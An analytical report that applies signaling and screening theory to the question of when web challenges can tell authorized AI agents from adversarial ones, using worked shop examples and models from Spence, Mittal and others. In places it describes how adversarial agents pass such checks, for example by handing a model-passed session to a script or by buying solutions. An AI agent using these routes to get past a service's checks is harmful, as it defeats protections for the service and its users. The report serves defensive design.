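# Challenges that separate authorized AI agents from adversarial ones

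## What would it mean for a challenge to tell authorized AI agents from adversarial ones?

In web security, a challenge is something a visitor must do or provide before a service admits it, such as solving a puzzle, running a computation, making a payment, leaving a deposit or presenting a credential. Websites have used challenges since the late 1990s, mostly to keep programs out and let people in. Many of the programs that visit today are AI agents, software in which a language model reads a page and chooses the next action, and some are carrying out tasks that people gave them. A service that wants to admit those agents has to distinguish authorized agents from adversarial ones. An authorized agent acts for a user or operator within the limits set by that person and the service. An adversarial agent has an operator who seeks access for a use that harms the service or its users.

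Suppose two agents request the login page of an online shop in the same second. Both run on the same publicly downloadable language model and drive the same browser software. One has instructions to buy running shoes through its user's own account. The other has instructions to try a list of stolen email addresses and passwords to find out which open an account at the shop, an attack called credential stuffing. The shop may see no difference between the two requests. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) sent scripted programs and AI agents through a test shopping site and found that clients using the same tools had identical network fingerprints (roughly, the way a program opens its encrypted connection and lays out its request). Ordinary Chrome browsers also matched several of the automated setups.

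### The players and what each one knows

Game theory has a standard model for this situation. In the version presented in *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, which economists call the sender's type. The receiver starts with a belief about how common each type is. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver sees it and chooses an action, and each one's gain depends on the type, the signal and the action. In the paper's running example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is good or a lemon and can offer a repair warranty of up to four months. The buyer sees only the warranty and has to name a price.

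At the shop, the sender is the agent together with its operator, since the operator bears the costs and collects the gains. The sender's type is authorized or adversarial, and the shop can admit the agent, slow it down or block it. Chargebacks and complaints may give the shop a fair idea of what share of its requests are adversarial, but it doesn't know which ones.

A made-up example shows why that matters. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are adversarial, and admitting an authorized agent earns the shop $2 on average, while admitting an adversarial one costs it $80. Admitting all 1,000 would earn $1,800 and lose $8,000, so a shop with no further information does best to block every agent, including the shoe buyer. Admitting every agent becomes profitable only when the adversarial share falls below 2/82, or about 2.4 percent.

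Slowing agents down is a compromise. A cap on login attempts per minute barely affects an agent that logs in once, but greatly slows one that has a million passwords to try. However, the site has to apply the cap to something, usually an internet address. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, points out in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that one address may carry all the users of a private network service, so a strict cap also restricts other users.

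In the used-car story, the informed party moves first by choosing a warranty, which is signaling. In screening, the uninformed party sets the terms first and the informed party responds. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) makes the same distinction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining the economics prize for George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, describes screening as offering a menu of contracts, where the informed party's choice reveals the hidden information. A shop that puts a puzzle on its login page is screening, while an operator who attaches a cryptographic signature to every request without being asked is signaling.

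Either way, the two sides need time to reach an equilibrium. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, describes an employer who guesses what a degree implies about ability, sets wages based on that guess, sees how the people hired perform, and revises the guess. The process reaches equilibrium when new evidence no longer contradicts the guess. The shop follows the same process, using fraud losses instead of job performance.

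In a separating equilibrium, the two types act differently. All 900 authorized agents pass the challenge, the 100 adversarial ones give up, and the shop can admit whoever passes. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike. If all 1,000 pass, the adversarial share is still 10 percent, so the shop has learned nothing and the effort spent on the puzzle is wasted. In a semi-separating equilibrium, one type sometimes imitates the other. If 20 of the 100 adversarial agents pass, they make up 20 of the 920 that pass, or about 2.2 percent. With the figures above, admitting all 920 gains the shop $1,800 and loses it $1,600. A challenge that some adversarial agents pass can therefore still be worth using, but the margin is thin, since the shop would lose money overall if 23 got through.

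In this report, inverted separation means that authorized agents stop at the challenge while adversarial ones pass. The two types still act differently, but a shop that admits whoever passes will admit the agents it wanted to keep out.

Spence's central assumption is that the signal costs less for the people the employer would want to hire. Otherwise, everyone would invest in the signal alike and the employer couldn't tell applicants apart. Spence calls observable traits that an applicant cannot change "indices". An agent has very few of these, because its operator can change the software, the address and the timing of requests (Xu and Li distrust the timing patterns in their own data for this reason). A challenge therefore has to rely mainly on a difference in cost between authorized and adversarial agents.

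### What the CAPTCHA took for granted

For more than two decades, services used challenges to find out whether a visitor was human. According to Rijo (2026), *Explaining CAPTCHA*, the search engine AltaVista put distorted text in front of its page-submission form in 1997, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined the term as a test that most humans can pass and current programs can't. One of its motivating cases was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

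Rijo describes the premise as economic because the task is cheap for a person and expensive for software. The 2003 definition instead compares success rates. As long as people succeed more often than programs, a site can repeat the test until the difference is as large as it needs. A program with one chance in ten of passing once has one in a hundred of passing twice. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in success rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the rounds. Two agents with the same model, tools and thinking budget have no gap, so repeating the test can't separate them. A puzzle could separate them only if passing costs their operators different amounts or admission is worth more to one operator than to the other.

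Von Ahn and colleagues knew that the human advantage might not last. They wrote that many people in AI already agreed that researchers would eventually solve every hard AI problem.

The more basic problem is that being human was only ever a proxy for being a welcome visitor. It worked while most programs were abusive and most people were customers. Automated clients made 57.4 percent of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026, according to Rijo, and many of those requests were presumably welcome. Cloudflare now writes of "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand.

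*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) lists four kinds of visitor that a site would want to treat differently: a personal agent reading for one user, a search crawler that sends readers back to the publisher, a crawler that collects training data for commercial models, and a malicious bot. According to the paper, sites block all of them by default because they can't tell them apart. This is slightly overstated, since Xu and Li name several companies, including Shopify, Stripe and GitHub, that offer agents their own entrance, but it seems fair for an ordinary site without one.

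### Is it a machine, whose machine is it, and will it behave?

A service can check different things about a visitor, and the literature often conflates them. A CAPTCHA tests whether the visitor is a machine. *Mandatory human participation* (Xu, Lipton and colleagues, 2003) was unusually clear about this, proposing to replace the question "who are you?" with "are you human?".

Recent work answers variants of the machine question very well. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports a classifier that sorted agents, crawlers and humans with 100 percent accuracy, using timing, network and behavioral traces from six agent frameworks on a test site. Xu and Li reverse the CAPTCHA by looking for evidence that a language model is taking part. Their verifier fills a template with random facts to make a report of about 600 to 1,100 words, then poses a question whose answer the client has to work out from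 the text. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per question (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two simple scripts answered 21 and 4 out of 100 correctly.

That may well be useful against junk from scripts, but it doesn't help with the shop's problem, because the shoe buyer and the password tester are both agents and both would pass. Xu and Li concede that an attacker can use a model to solve the challenge and then abuse the service. The fingerprint classifier has the same limit, since it identifies the kind of client but not its purpose.

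Knowing whose machine it is comes closer to establishing authorization. An authorized agent has somebody's permission, which a service can check only if it can connect the agent to that person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to tell the actions of an agent that operates a browser as the user would from the user's own. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard by which an automated client signs its requests with a cryptographic key, helps a little. But a signature may establish only which company's platform sent the request, and the shoe buyer and the password tester could be customers of the same platform. Akamai, which sells bot filtering, says a site has to identify the users behind an agent to stop one who misuses it without blocking the others.

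The shop cares most about whether the agent will behave, which it has to predict because a request can't show future conduct. It can look at a record of past conduct, or make misconduct cost the operator more than it brings in.

Authorization consists of a permission and conduct that stays within it, so it depends on the second and third answers. Both agents at the login page are machines, so learning that an agent is a machine leaves the shop's estimate at 10 percent adversarial. The machine question would be enough only for a service that turned away all machines, including the shoe buyer.

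### One label, many motives

Operators of adversarial agents have very different amounts at stake. Akamai's category of bad bots consists mostly of scrapers, which copy content, but it also includes programs that open fake accounts and programs that try stolen passwords. One copied page is usually worth very little, and the scraper's business depends on volume. A fake account can bring in a free trial or a vote, and a hijacked account may hold a stored payment card. The value of one admission to the operator (written v below) can therefore differ by orders of magnitude between adversarial agents, and a challenge that drives scrapers away may not slow an account thief. Spence similarly noted that education may act as a signal for some types of job but not for others.

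Some traffic is only partly authorized but isn't meant as an attack. *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026) describes a 31-day episode at a large consumer platform. An open-source library let AI assistants and home automation systems log in for real users, with those users' valid passwords, and fetch their data. The users had agreed to this, but the platform had not. Cequence, the security company where Harrell directs product marketing, blocked 3.51 million login attempts, up to 241,000 in a day.

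Harrell concludes that intent makes no difference to the security profile. That is right about the platform's computing bill, and the accounts did hold health and fitness data that regulators protect, but it seems wrong about the choice of a challenge. The library's maintainer retired it within weeks, citing login barriers, whereas someone who empties accounts for a living has more reason to keep going. This is one case, reported by the vendor, with no thieves to compare against. A platform could also turn many of the library's users into authorized ones by offering a sanctioned way to fetch their own data, which would not win over the password tester.

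### What an agent does once it is inside

In the used-car model, the car's type, good or lemon, is fixed before the game begins, and nothing the seller does afterwards changes it. An operator's purpose at the moment of the request is also hidden and already fixed, but later conduct is not yet fixed. Economists call the first problem hidden information and the second hidden action. A challenge posed before granting access addresses only hidden information.

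An agent can identify itself truthfully and still be misused afterward. In Akamai's example, an agent that searches for a product, logs in and pays is doing what the shop wants. Somebody then tricks the same agent, already identified and trusted, into buying many items during a sale through various accounts.

An operator can also plan the change. Xu and Li point out that a client may use a language model to pass their test and then hand the session to a script. Over 1,000 scripted requests, the 1,647 tokens used on the test average fewer than two per request. More frequent tests would raise that average, but for authorized agents as well. Cloudflare describes a similar weakness in Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens that show a client has already passed some check. If a client receives 100 of these tokens and starts to overload a site after the first session or two, nobody can cancel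 the ones it has left.

Cloudflare has since launched Precursor, which monitors a visitor's behavior throughout the session instead of checking once at the start, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Monitoring only helps if the service can act on misconduct that begins after admission, so the service needs something it can still take away, such as access, a deposit or a good record.

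## When does a costly challenge separate the two types?

An operator whose agent meets a challenge weighs the cost of passing, c, against the value of admission, v. Here c is what the operator pays to pass once by the cheapest route, which may be running a model for longer, paying a person or buying the answer from a solver service (a business that completes challenges for a fee). The agent passes if c is no greater than v and gives up otherwise.

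The value of admission and the cost of passing are both easy to misjudge. The value is the operator's gain over the next best option. If another shop sells the same $120 running shoes at nearly the same price, the shoe buyer loses only a little convenience by leaving, so v may be a few cents. The cost of passing includes failed attempts, so at 2 cents an attempt and one success in four, a pass costs 8 cents on average. Spence counted time and "psychic" costs as signaling costs alongside money, and a user who waits for an agent to finish a puzzle bears both.

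With the subscript A for authorized agents and M for adversarial ones, a challenge separates the two types if

c_A ≤ v_A and c_M > v_M.

Neither inequality compares c_A with c_M. An adversarial agent could give up even when its cost is lower than an authorized agent's, because admission is worth so little to its operator, or pass at a much higher cost if admission is worth enough.

### The cost-to-value ratio

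A service can usually adjust how hard its challenge is. Let d stand for the difficulty, in units such as seconds of computation or images to label, and suppose that cost rises in proportion to it, at k_A per unit for authorized agents and k_M per unit for adversarial ones. Authorized agents then pass at any difficulty up to v_A/k_A, and adversarial agents at any difficulty up to v_M/k_M. A difficulty that admits the authorized agents and stops the adversarial ones exists only if the adversarial limit is lower. Turning both fractions upside down gives

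k_M/v_M > k_A/v_A.

An operator's cost-to-value ratio, k/v, is the share of the value of admission that each unit of difficulty uses up. A suitable difficulty exists only when the adversary's ratio is higher than the authorized operator's, or equivalently, when k_M/k_A exceeds v_M/v_A. For example, if the adversary values admission four times as much, each unit of difficulty must cost it more than four times as much.

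Whether a costly challenge separates the two types depends on the adversary. In an invented example, one admission to the shop is worth $0.50 to an authorized agent's operator, $0.01 to a scraper and $2.00 to an account thief, and a given challenge costs all three the same.

| Cost of passing | Authorized agent (v = $0.50) | Scraper (v = $0.01) | Account thief (v = $2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.005 | passes | passes | passes |
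| $0.05 | passes | stops | passes |
| $1.00 | stops | stops | passes |
| $3.00 | stops | stops | stops |

A challenge that costs more than $0.01 and at most $0.50 stops the scraper and admits the authorized agent. Any cost high enough to stop the thief also stops the authorized agent, and a cost between $0.50 and $2.00 admits the thief but stops the authorized agent.

A challenge can deter the scraper even if it costs the scraper much less than it costs the authorized agent. If the scraper paid a tenth as much, a challenge costing the authorized agent $0.20 would cost the scraper $0.02, which is still twice what a page is worth to it. To deter the thief but not the shoe buyer, a challenge would have to cost the thief more than four times as much. At five times, a challenge costing the shoe buyer $0.45 would cost the thief $2.25, enough to separate them.

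The adversaries who give up first may do the least damage. In the earlier example, 100 adversarial requests cost the shop $8,000. Suppose 80 of them come from scrapers and cost the shop $1 each, while 20 come from thieves and cost it $396 each. If a five-cent challenge deters only the scrapers, it removes 80 percent of the adversarial requests but only 1 percent of the losses. A service that judges the challenge by how much traffic it turns away would therefore overestimate its benefit.

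### Spence's window and the single-crossing condition

Spence derived the same kind of window for education. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is more productive, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Each unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5. Less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If the unit costs are a₁ for less productive workers and a₂ for more productive workers, the window runs from 1/a₁ to 1/a₂.

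The numerator 1 in both fractions is the raise from 1 to 2, which is worth the same to everybody. Replacing it with a different value for each type gives the limits v_M/k_M and v_A/k_A, so Spence's window is the special case in which only costs differ. The five-cent challenge costs the scraper and the shoe buyer the same but still separates them, because they place different values on getting in. Spence's remark that education could never convey useful information if it cost both groups the same is therefore correct for his job market but doesn't extend to this challenge.

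A difference in value can have the same effect as a difference in cost, because dividing an operator's gains and costs by the same number changes none of its decisions. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) uses this step to translate another model into its own. Someone of type θ who gains θ times the observer's estimate and bears a cost of a for the signal behaves like someone who gains the estimate itself and bears a cost of a/θ. In labor markets this usually helps separate the types, since people with more ability tend to gain at least as much from recognition, but with account thieves it works against the service.

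Economists call the general requirement the single-crossing condition. It holds when a harder challenge always deters the adversarial type more than the authorized type. Suppose the shop admits agents with some probability, which it would have to raise by k/v to compensate an operator for one more unit of difficulty. If we plot the probability of admission against difficulty, the combinations that leave an operator equally well off lie on a line with slope k/v. If k/v is higher for the adversary, its lines are steeper, so a line of one type can cross a line of the other only once.

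The word "always" rules out some realistic cost curves. In Vaccari (2026), *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, job applicants can write a cover letter by hand or pay for AI assistance, and the employer sees only the letter. Weaker applicants save more effort with the AI, so they start using it at a lower letter quality than stronger applicants do. Over some range of quality, a weak applicant using the AI can therefore improve the letter at a lower cost than a strong applicant who still writes by hand.

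As an example that fits Vaccari's assumptions, suppose each unit of a letter's quality costs a strong applicant 1 by hand and a weak one 2. The AI service charges a membership fee of 2 plus 0.3 per unit, and editing takes effort worth 0.4 per unit for the strong applicant and 0.5 for the weak one. The weak applicant subscribes once the letter needs about 1.7 units, and the strong one only at about 6.7. Between those points, each further unit costs the weak applicant 0.8 and the strong one 1, so raising the standard narrows the gap in total cost. If passing for a strong applicant is worth 6 to both, any standard between 3 and 6 units would have separated them before the AI service existed. With the service, only a standard between 5 and 6 does, so the employer can still tell them apart, but the strong applicant has to produce at least 5 units of quality instead of 3.

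A cost difference in the right direction may not be enough to separate the two types. Spence's example fails if education is available only in amounts of one or three units, because three units cost the more productive workers too much and one unit doesn't distinguish them from the less productive. A shop has the same problem with its scraper if it can choose only between a free checkbox and a $3 identity check. Even when a suitable level is available, separation is possible but not guaranteed, because an outcome in which both types act alike can also be stable.

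### What the authorized agent has to pay

In this model, once a challenge is hard enough to stop the adversary, making it harder improves the sorting "not one bit", in Spence's words. Against the scraper, a challenge costing slightly over a cent works as well as one costing 40 cents, although a real service would want some margin in case it misjudged the scraper's value.

A challenge can separate the two types and still use up most of the benefit of admitting the authorized agent. The lowest difficulty that separates them is just above v_M/k_M, where the authorized agent gives up a share of its value equal to its own cost-to-value ratio divided by the adversary's. That share is 2 percent against the scraper with equal costs, but 80 percent, or 40 of the shoe buyer's 50 cents, against a thief who pays five times as much as the shoe buyer to pass.

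Frankel and Kartik find a similar pattern with a continuous range of types. In their main case, signaling uses up a share β/(β + σ) of each type's gain, where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived type and σ measures how quickly the cost advantage of higher types grows. In the standard textbook example, the share is exactly half. Changing the signal's difficulty for everyone doesn't change the share, because if each unit becomes twice as costly, half as many units are enough. The share falls only if higher types have a larger relative cost advantage or rewards rise less steeply.

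If the authorized agent's unit cost is zero, its share is zero too. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a broad class of signaling models, a signal can be honest without costing the honest sender anything, contrary to the handicap principle in biology. Honesty depends on how a sender's payoff would change if it departed from the honest signal. The honest signal itself can have any cost, even a negative one. In the shop example, c_A therefore has an upper limit but no lower one. The adversary is kept out by a cost it would incur if it tried to pass, and it never incurs that cost when the separation works. A deposit that authorized agents get back relies on the same fact.

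### Costs that an operator pays only once

The calculations so far assume that every admission costs the same. But with many challenges, an operator may pay once for a verified account, or for a programmer to write a script that solves a site's puzzle, and then reuse that account or script repeatedly.

A credential that costs $5 and has no limit on visits works out to $0.50 per visit over 10 visits, which is the most the shoe buyer's operator would pay. Over 10,000 visits it works out to $0.0005 per visit, a twentieth of what a visit is worth to the scraper. An authorized agent that visits only five times would pay $1 per visit, so it gives up. The scraper breaks even at 500 visits, and the thief makes a profit by the third. Because frequent visitors pay less per visit, the charge keeps out the occasional shopper and admits the scraper and the thief, which is inverted separation. For one-off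 costs, the service therefore has to compare the charge with the total value of the visits it covers.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) formalizes this for open networks such as Bitcoin, where one adversary can pose as many participants. It defines C(s, T) as the least an adversary must spend to keep the influence of s independent participants over T periods. C grows more slowly than s × T if the adversary can divide a resource into parts, add the parts' influence together, reuse them in later periods and move them between identities. Mining hardware is such a resource, because the owner buys it once and keeps using it. If each participant instead needs a separate channel whose output expires at the end of the period and cannot go to anyone else, C grows at least in proportion to s × T.

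A script or a reusable account, like the hardware, is a one-time cost. A new puzzle at every visit comes closer to a recurring cost, provided that nobody can store or resell the answers. Maleki and colleagues apply the same condition to Privacy Pass tokens and to World ID, which ties a credential to one person's biometrics. These systems' guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

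This result is about costs alone, so it can't establish separation. A thief who pays ten cents a visit has costs that grow in proportion to the number of visits, but still makes $1.90 on each. The result does show what a service can change. If the shop lets each $5 credential cover at most 100 visits, the scraper pays at least five cents a visit and gives up. The cap doesn't help the shopper who comes three times and still pays $1.67 a visit.

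An agent platform could bring c_A close to zero by buying one credential and spreading the cost over all its customers. But the password tester could also be a customer, and would then get the same low cost.

Spence explicitly limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, which describes job seekers but not scrapers. A degree also belongs to one person with one career, so a graduate can't spread its cost over many careers. The cost of an online credential can be spread over many uses unless someone builds in a limit.

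### Mittal's model of agents that advertise their skills

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) is the closest existing application of this theory to AI agents, and it concerns the competence of agents that other agents hire. Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let an agent publish a list of its skills. A planning agent might hire an agent that lists summarizing a contract's indemnification clauses as a skill, and receive a fluent summary that gets wrong who indemnifies whom. A reliable agent's listing would have looked the same.

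In the model, a type H provider completes a task correctly with probability r_H, and a type L provider does so with a lower probability, r_L. Callers cannot see a provider's type. A provider earns more when callers believe it is more reliable, by getting more work or charging higher fees. The gain from recognition, g, is how much more a provider earns when callers believe it is type H than when they believe it is type L. Both types have the same g.

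Theorem 1 covers advertisements that cost nothing and that nobody checks. Suppose one advertisement led callers to expect more of a provider than another did. Any provider using the weaker one would switch, since switching is free. So in a stable outcome, every advertisement leads callers to the same belief, and they treat every provider as average. If half the providers succeed 92 percent of the time and half succeed 55 percent of the time, callers treat each one as if it succeeded 73.5 percent of the time.

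Mittal also concludes that if providers could pay to become reliable, none would, because callers would not notice the improvement. Eventually all of them would be of type L. Reliable providers with better opportunities elsewhere may also leave.

Theorem 2 adds a credential, which a provider could earn by completing a task whose answer the caller already knows, or by passing an independent evaluation. It costs an H provider c_H and an L provider c_H + c, where the extra cost c is greater than zero. The types separate if and only if

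c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g.

A costly challenge separates the two types when an honest provider's cost, c_H, is at most the gain from recognition, g, and an impostor's total cost is greater than g. For instance, if g = 0.37 and c_H = 0.10, the extra cost of faking must exceed 0.27.

To prove sufficiency, Mittal checks each party in turn. An H provider gets the credential because the gain g outweighs its cost c_H. An L provider does not, because its cost would exceed the same gain. Callers are therefore right to infer that a provider with the credential is an H. To show that the conditions are also necessary, Mittal has to rule out the reverse case, in which only L providers hold the credential. If the credential were worth getting for L providers, an H provider could get the same gain at a lower cost, so it would get the credential too, and L providers would no longer be the only holders.

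Mittal also ran a simulation, a few hundred lines of Python, in which providers repeatedly choose whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise. In it, r_L is 0.55 and r_H is 0.92, so g is 0.37. The results are averaged over 24 runs with different random seeds. When callers accept advertisements without checking them, the reliability they get falls to 0.55 within a few rounds. With a screening cost of 1.5 times g, reliability stays near 0.92 and 58 percent of providers invest, close to the predicted 58.3 percent. As the screening cost rises past g, the share of providers that advertise falsely drops from a majority to almost none, and reliability jumps from about 0.65 to 0.92.

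This agreement shows little more than that the program follows the theorems. Mittal assumed every parameter value and a perfect check of the answers, and the simulation queries no language model. Mittal acknowledges this and gives the magnitudes no empirical weight. The sharp flip at g is therefore not evidence of how real agents respond to a more expensive test.

### Does the cost gap exist for adversarial agents?

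Theorem 1 also applies to the shop, because its proof assumes only that senders lose nothing by making a claim and that they all want the better treatment. An agent's written claim to be authorized meets both conditions, so it can't separate the types.

Theorem 2 relies on much stronger assumptions. Mittal's impostor faces an extra cost c because it lacks the skill that the test measures, but the password tester and the shoe buyer run on the same model, so c may be zero. If c is zero, the conditions require c_H to be both at most g and greater than g, which is impossible for any credential.

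The two operators may also value admission differently, but Mittal uses a single value, g, for both. With separate values, the conditions become c_A ≤ v_A and c_A + c > v_M. For the thief, v_M is $2.00 and c_A can be at most $0.50, so the extra cost of passing, c, would have to exceed $1.50.

Even the competence gap in Mittal's simulation would not guarantee that. Suppose a test can be retried, each attempt costs the same, and the two types succeed 92 and 55 percent of the time. The weaker agent then spends about 1.7 times as much per pass, short of the factor of four needed against the thief. Requiring three correct answers in a row would raise the factor to about 4.7, because a real difference in skill compounds across questions.

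Mittal's argument against the reverse case also fails once the two types value passing differently. If a credential costs the shoe buyer $0.60 and the thief $0.90, faking is more expensive than honesty, as Mittal assumes. The shoe buyer still stops and the thief still passes, because passing is worth less than $0.60 to the buyer and more than $0.90 to the thief.

Mittal calls overclaiming non-adversarial because the agent is faithfully reporting a mistaken belief about itself. This fits a little awkwardly with the theorems, in which type L providers weigh the cost of faking against the gain. An agent that sincerely believed in its own skill would take the test and fail. The account thief doesn't raise this problem, because it knows it is being deceptive.

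So the cost gap in Theorem 2 has to be shown for each challenge, and there are reasons to doubt that it exists. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied one such gap on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs with a written proposal and a bid. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted who would complete the job. Afterward, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, better-tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

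In a simulation fitted to the earlier data, with the signal removed, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The loss of information itself appears in the platform's own records. These workers did differ in ability, which should help a signal work, but easily produced text was still enough to undo it.

Separating the two types is also harder when adversaries can buy solutions. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. A separating equilibrium still exists, but purchases by less able workers raise the standard that abler workers must meet. For a challenge, the price of a bought solution caps c_M. If someone will solve the challenge for $1, a thief who gains $2 will pass it, and making the challenge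 harder helps only if the price also rises. An authorized agent whose operator refuses to buy solutions has no such cap on its cost.

A challenge could even burden authorized users more than adversaries. Cetemen and Ozdenoren assume that everyone is equally good at using AI, and contrast this with earlier work by Frankel and Kartik in which people also differ in their skill at manipulating a signal. In that work, the signal partly reveals who is good at gaming it. An operator who attacks login pages for a living has had more practice with challenges than someone buying shoes. Delay can have the same effect. If a waiting user's time is worth $18 an hour, a ten-second puzzle costs five cents, while the wait hardly affects a scraper running a thousand sessions in parallel.

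A cost gap between the two types is more plausible when passing depends on something other than the agent's skill. Vaccari includes a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial, where AI substitutes poorly for the applicant and abler people have a larger cost advantage than in writing. The nearest equivalent for a web agent might be an established customer account, which the shoe buyer already has and an impostor would need to steal or build up. Whether that is expensive enough depends on the market for stolen accounts. To show that a challenge separates the types, a service would need to know what an adversarial operator pays per pass at volume and what a single pass costs an authorized agent, including the time spent waiting.

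## When do both types pool, and what lies between pooling and separation?

An operator compares the cost of passing with the value of admission. The service has to make a comparison of its own once it sees who passed. Let B be what it gains from admitting an authorized agent and D what it loses from admitting an adversarial one. If an agent is authorized with probability p, admitting it brings pB − (1 − p)D on average, while blocking it brings nothing. The service should therefore admit the agent if

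p ≥ D/(B + D).

At the login page, where B was $2 and D was $80, this threshold is about 97.6 percent. The examples below use milder invented figures, a gain of $1 and a loss of $4, which give a threshold of 80 percent, or four authorized agents for every adversarial one.

### Admitting everyone or blocking everyone

When both types act alike, the service can base its decision only on the share of requests that come from authorized agents. If 900 of 1,000 requests are authorized, the shop admits everyone, gaining $900 and losing $400. If only 600 are authorized, admitting everyone would gain $600 and lose $1,600, so the shop blocks everyone.

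When both types pool on admission, agents may still solve puzzles, as long as a puzzle costs every operator less than admission is worth to that operator. When both types pool on blocking, no agent solves a puzzle because passing wouldn't get it admitted, so the shop collects no evidence about which agents would have passed.

The switch between the two pools is abrupt. Suppose authorized requests stay at 900 while adversarial ones rise from 100. At 225 adversarial requests, the authorized share is exactly 80 percent. Beyond that, the shop does best to block everyone, including the 900 authorized agents, whose conduct hasn't changed.

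Blocking every agent can also become the better choice if enough authorized agents leave, as reliable providers may do in Mittal's market without verification. When providers differ across many grades of quality, each departure lowers the average and can trigger the next. A shop that slows every agent down because it can't tell them apart runs the same risk, since shoe buyers can go to another shop. If the delay drives away more than 500 of the 900 authorized agents while the 100 adversarial ones wait, the shop should block the agents that remain.

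### When only some adversaries try

Suppose 600 of 1,000 requests are authorized and the other 400 come from scrapers. Passing the shop's new challenge costs a scraper $0.002, and admission is worth $0.01 to the scraper. If the shop admitted every agent that passed, all the scrapers would pass and the shop would lose money. If it admitted none, no agent would attempt the challenge. So in any stable outcome where some agents get in, the shop admits only a fraction of those that pass.

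Let q be the probability that a scraper attempts the challenge, and a the share of passing agents that the shop admits. The shop is willing to admit some passing agents and refuse others only if admitting and refusing are equally good, so a passing agent must be authorized with a probability of exactly 0.8. By Bayes' rule,

0.6/(0.6 + 0.4q) = 0.8, so q = 0.375.

A scraper is willing to try sometimes and hold back at other times only if an attempt breaks even on average:

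a × $0.01 = $0.002, so a = 0.2.

All 600 authorized agents pass, along with 150 of the 400 scrapers. The shop admits a fifth of these 750 at random, which lets in 120 authorized agents and 30 scrapers. Passing raises the odds that an agent is authorized from 1.5:1 to 4:1, which is the threshold. The odds can't stay above 4:1, because the shop would then admit every agent that passed, and more scrapers would try to pass.

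The shop gains $120 and loses $120, so it ends up no better off than if it had blocked everyone. The scrapers also break even. Only the authorized agents gain, and only if a one-in-five chance of admission is worth the cost of passing. In general they take part if a × v_A ≥ c_A, and since a equals c_M/v_M, this means

c_A/v_A ≤ c_M/v_M.

This cost-to-value comparison decides whether full separation is possible. The shoe buyer values admission at 50 cents and would accept a cost of up to 10 cents, so a puzzle that takes five cents' worth of waiting time is still worthwhile. The arrangement fails against the account thief. If passing also costs the thief five cents and admission is worth $2.00 to the thief, the thief breaks even when the shop admits one passing agent in 40. At that rate, the shoe buyer would pay five cents for a chance worth 1.25 cents, and would leave. Only thieves would pass,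 so the shop would go back to blocking everyone.

Making the challenge harder can leave the number of scrapers attempting it unchanged, because the formula for q contains the authorized share, B and D, but not the cost of passing. If the cost to a scraper rises from $0.002 to $0.008, the same 150 scrapers attempt the challenge, but the shop admits 80 percent of passing agents instead of 20 percent. Even if the shoe buyer's cost also quadruples, to 20 cents, its average net gain rises from 5 cents to 20 cents. Once the cost to a scraper exceeds one cent, all the scrapers stop. A shop that tracked only the proportion of scrapers among passing agents would see no improvement until that point, and might wrongly give up on harder challenges.

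This can work without anyone tossing a coin if some scraper operators try while others don't, and the shop sends a random four-fifths of passing agents to a check that turns them away. Real services probably reach the balance only roughly. If too many scrapers try, the shop's losses grow and it becomes stricter. Fewer scrapers then try, and the shop relaxes again.

### How beliefs keep a pool in place

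With the same figures, the shop could also block everyone, and that outcome is stable too. Which outcome occurs depends on what the shop would believe about an agent that did something no agent currently does. Bayes' rule determines how a receiver updates on signals that senders actually use, but it doesn't apply to a signal with zero probability, so the receiver can believe almost anything about that signal. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, trace the large number of equilibria in signaling games to this freedom.

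Kreps and Sobel describe receivers who threaten "with beliefs". The receiver assumes that any unexpected signal comes from the worst type and responds accordingly, which discourages everyone from sending it. A shop might, for example, block all agents and assume that any agent presenting an optional signed credential is a thief trying to look respectable. No operator would then pay for the credential, so the shop would never see evidence that its assumption was wrong. Spence's employer, by contrast, does get new evidence and revises a mistaken belief when the evidence contradicts it.

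Cho and Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion to rule out some of these beliefs. As Kreps and Sobel formalize it, the receiver rules out any type that could not beat its current equilibrium payoff by sending the unexpected signal, even with the most favorable response. The equilibrium fails the criterion if some remaining type would then be sure to gain from sending the signal.

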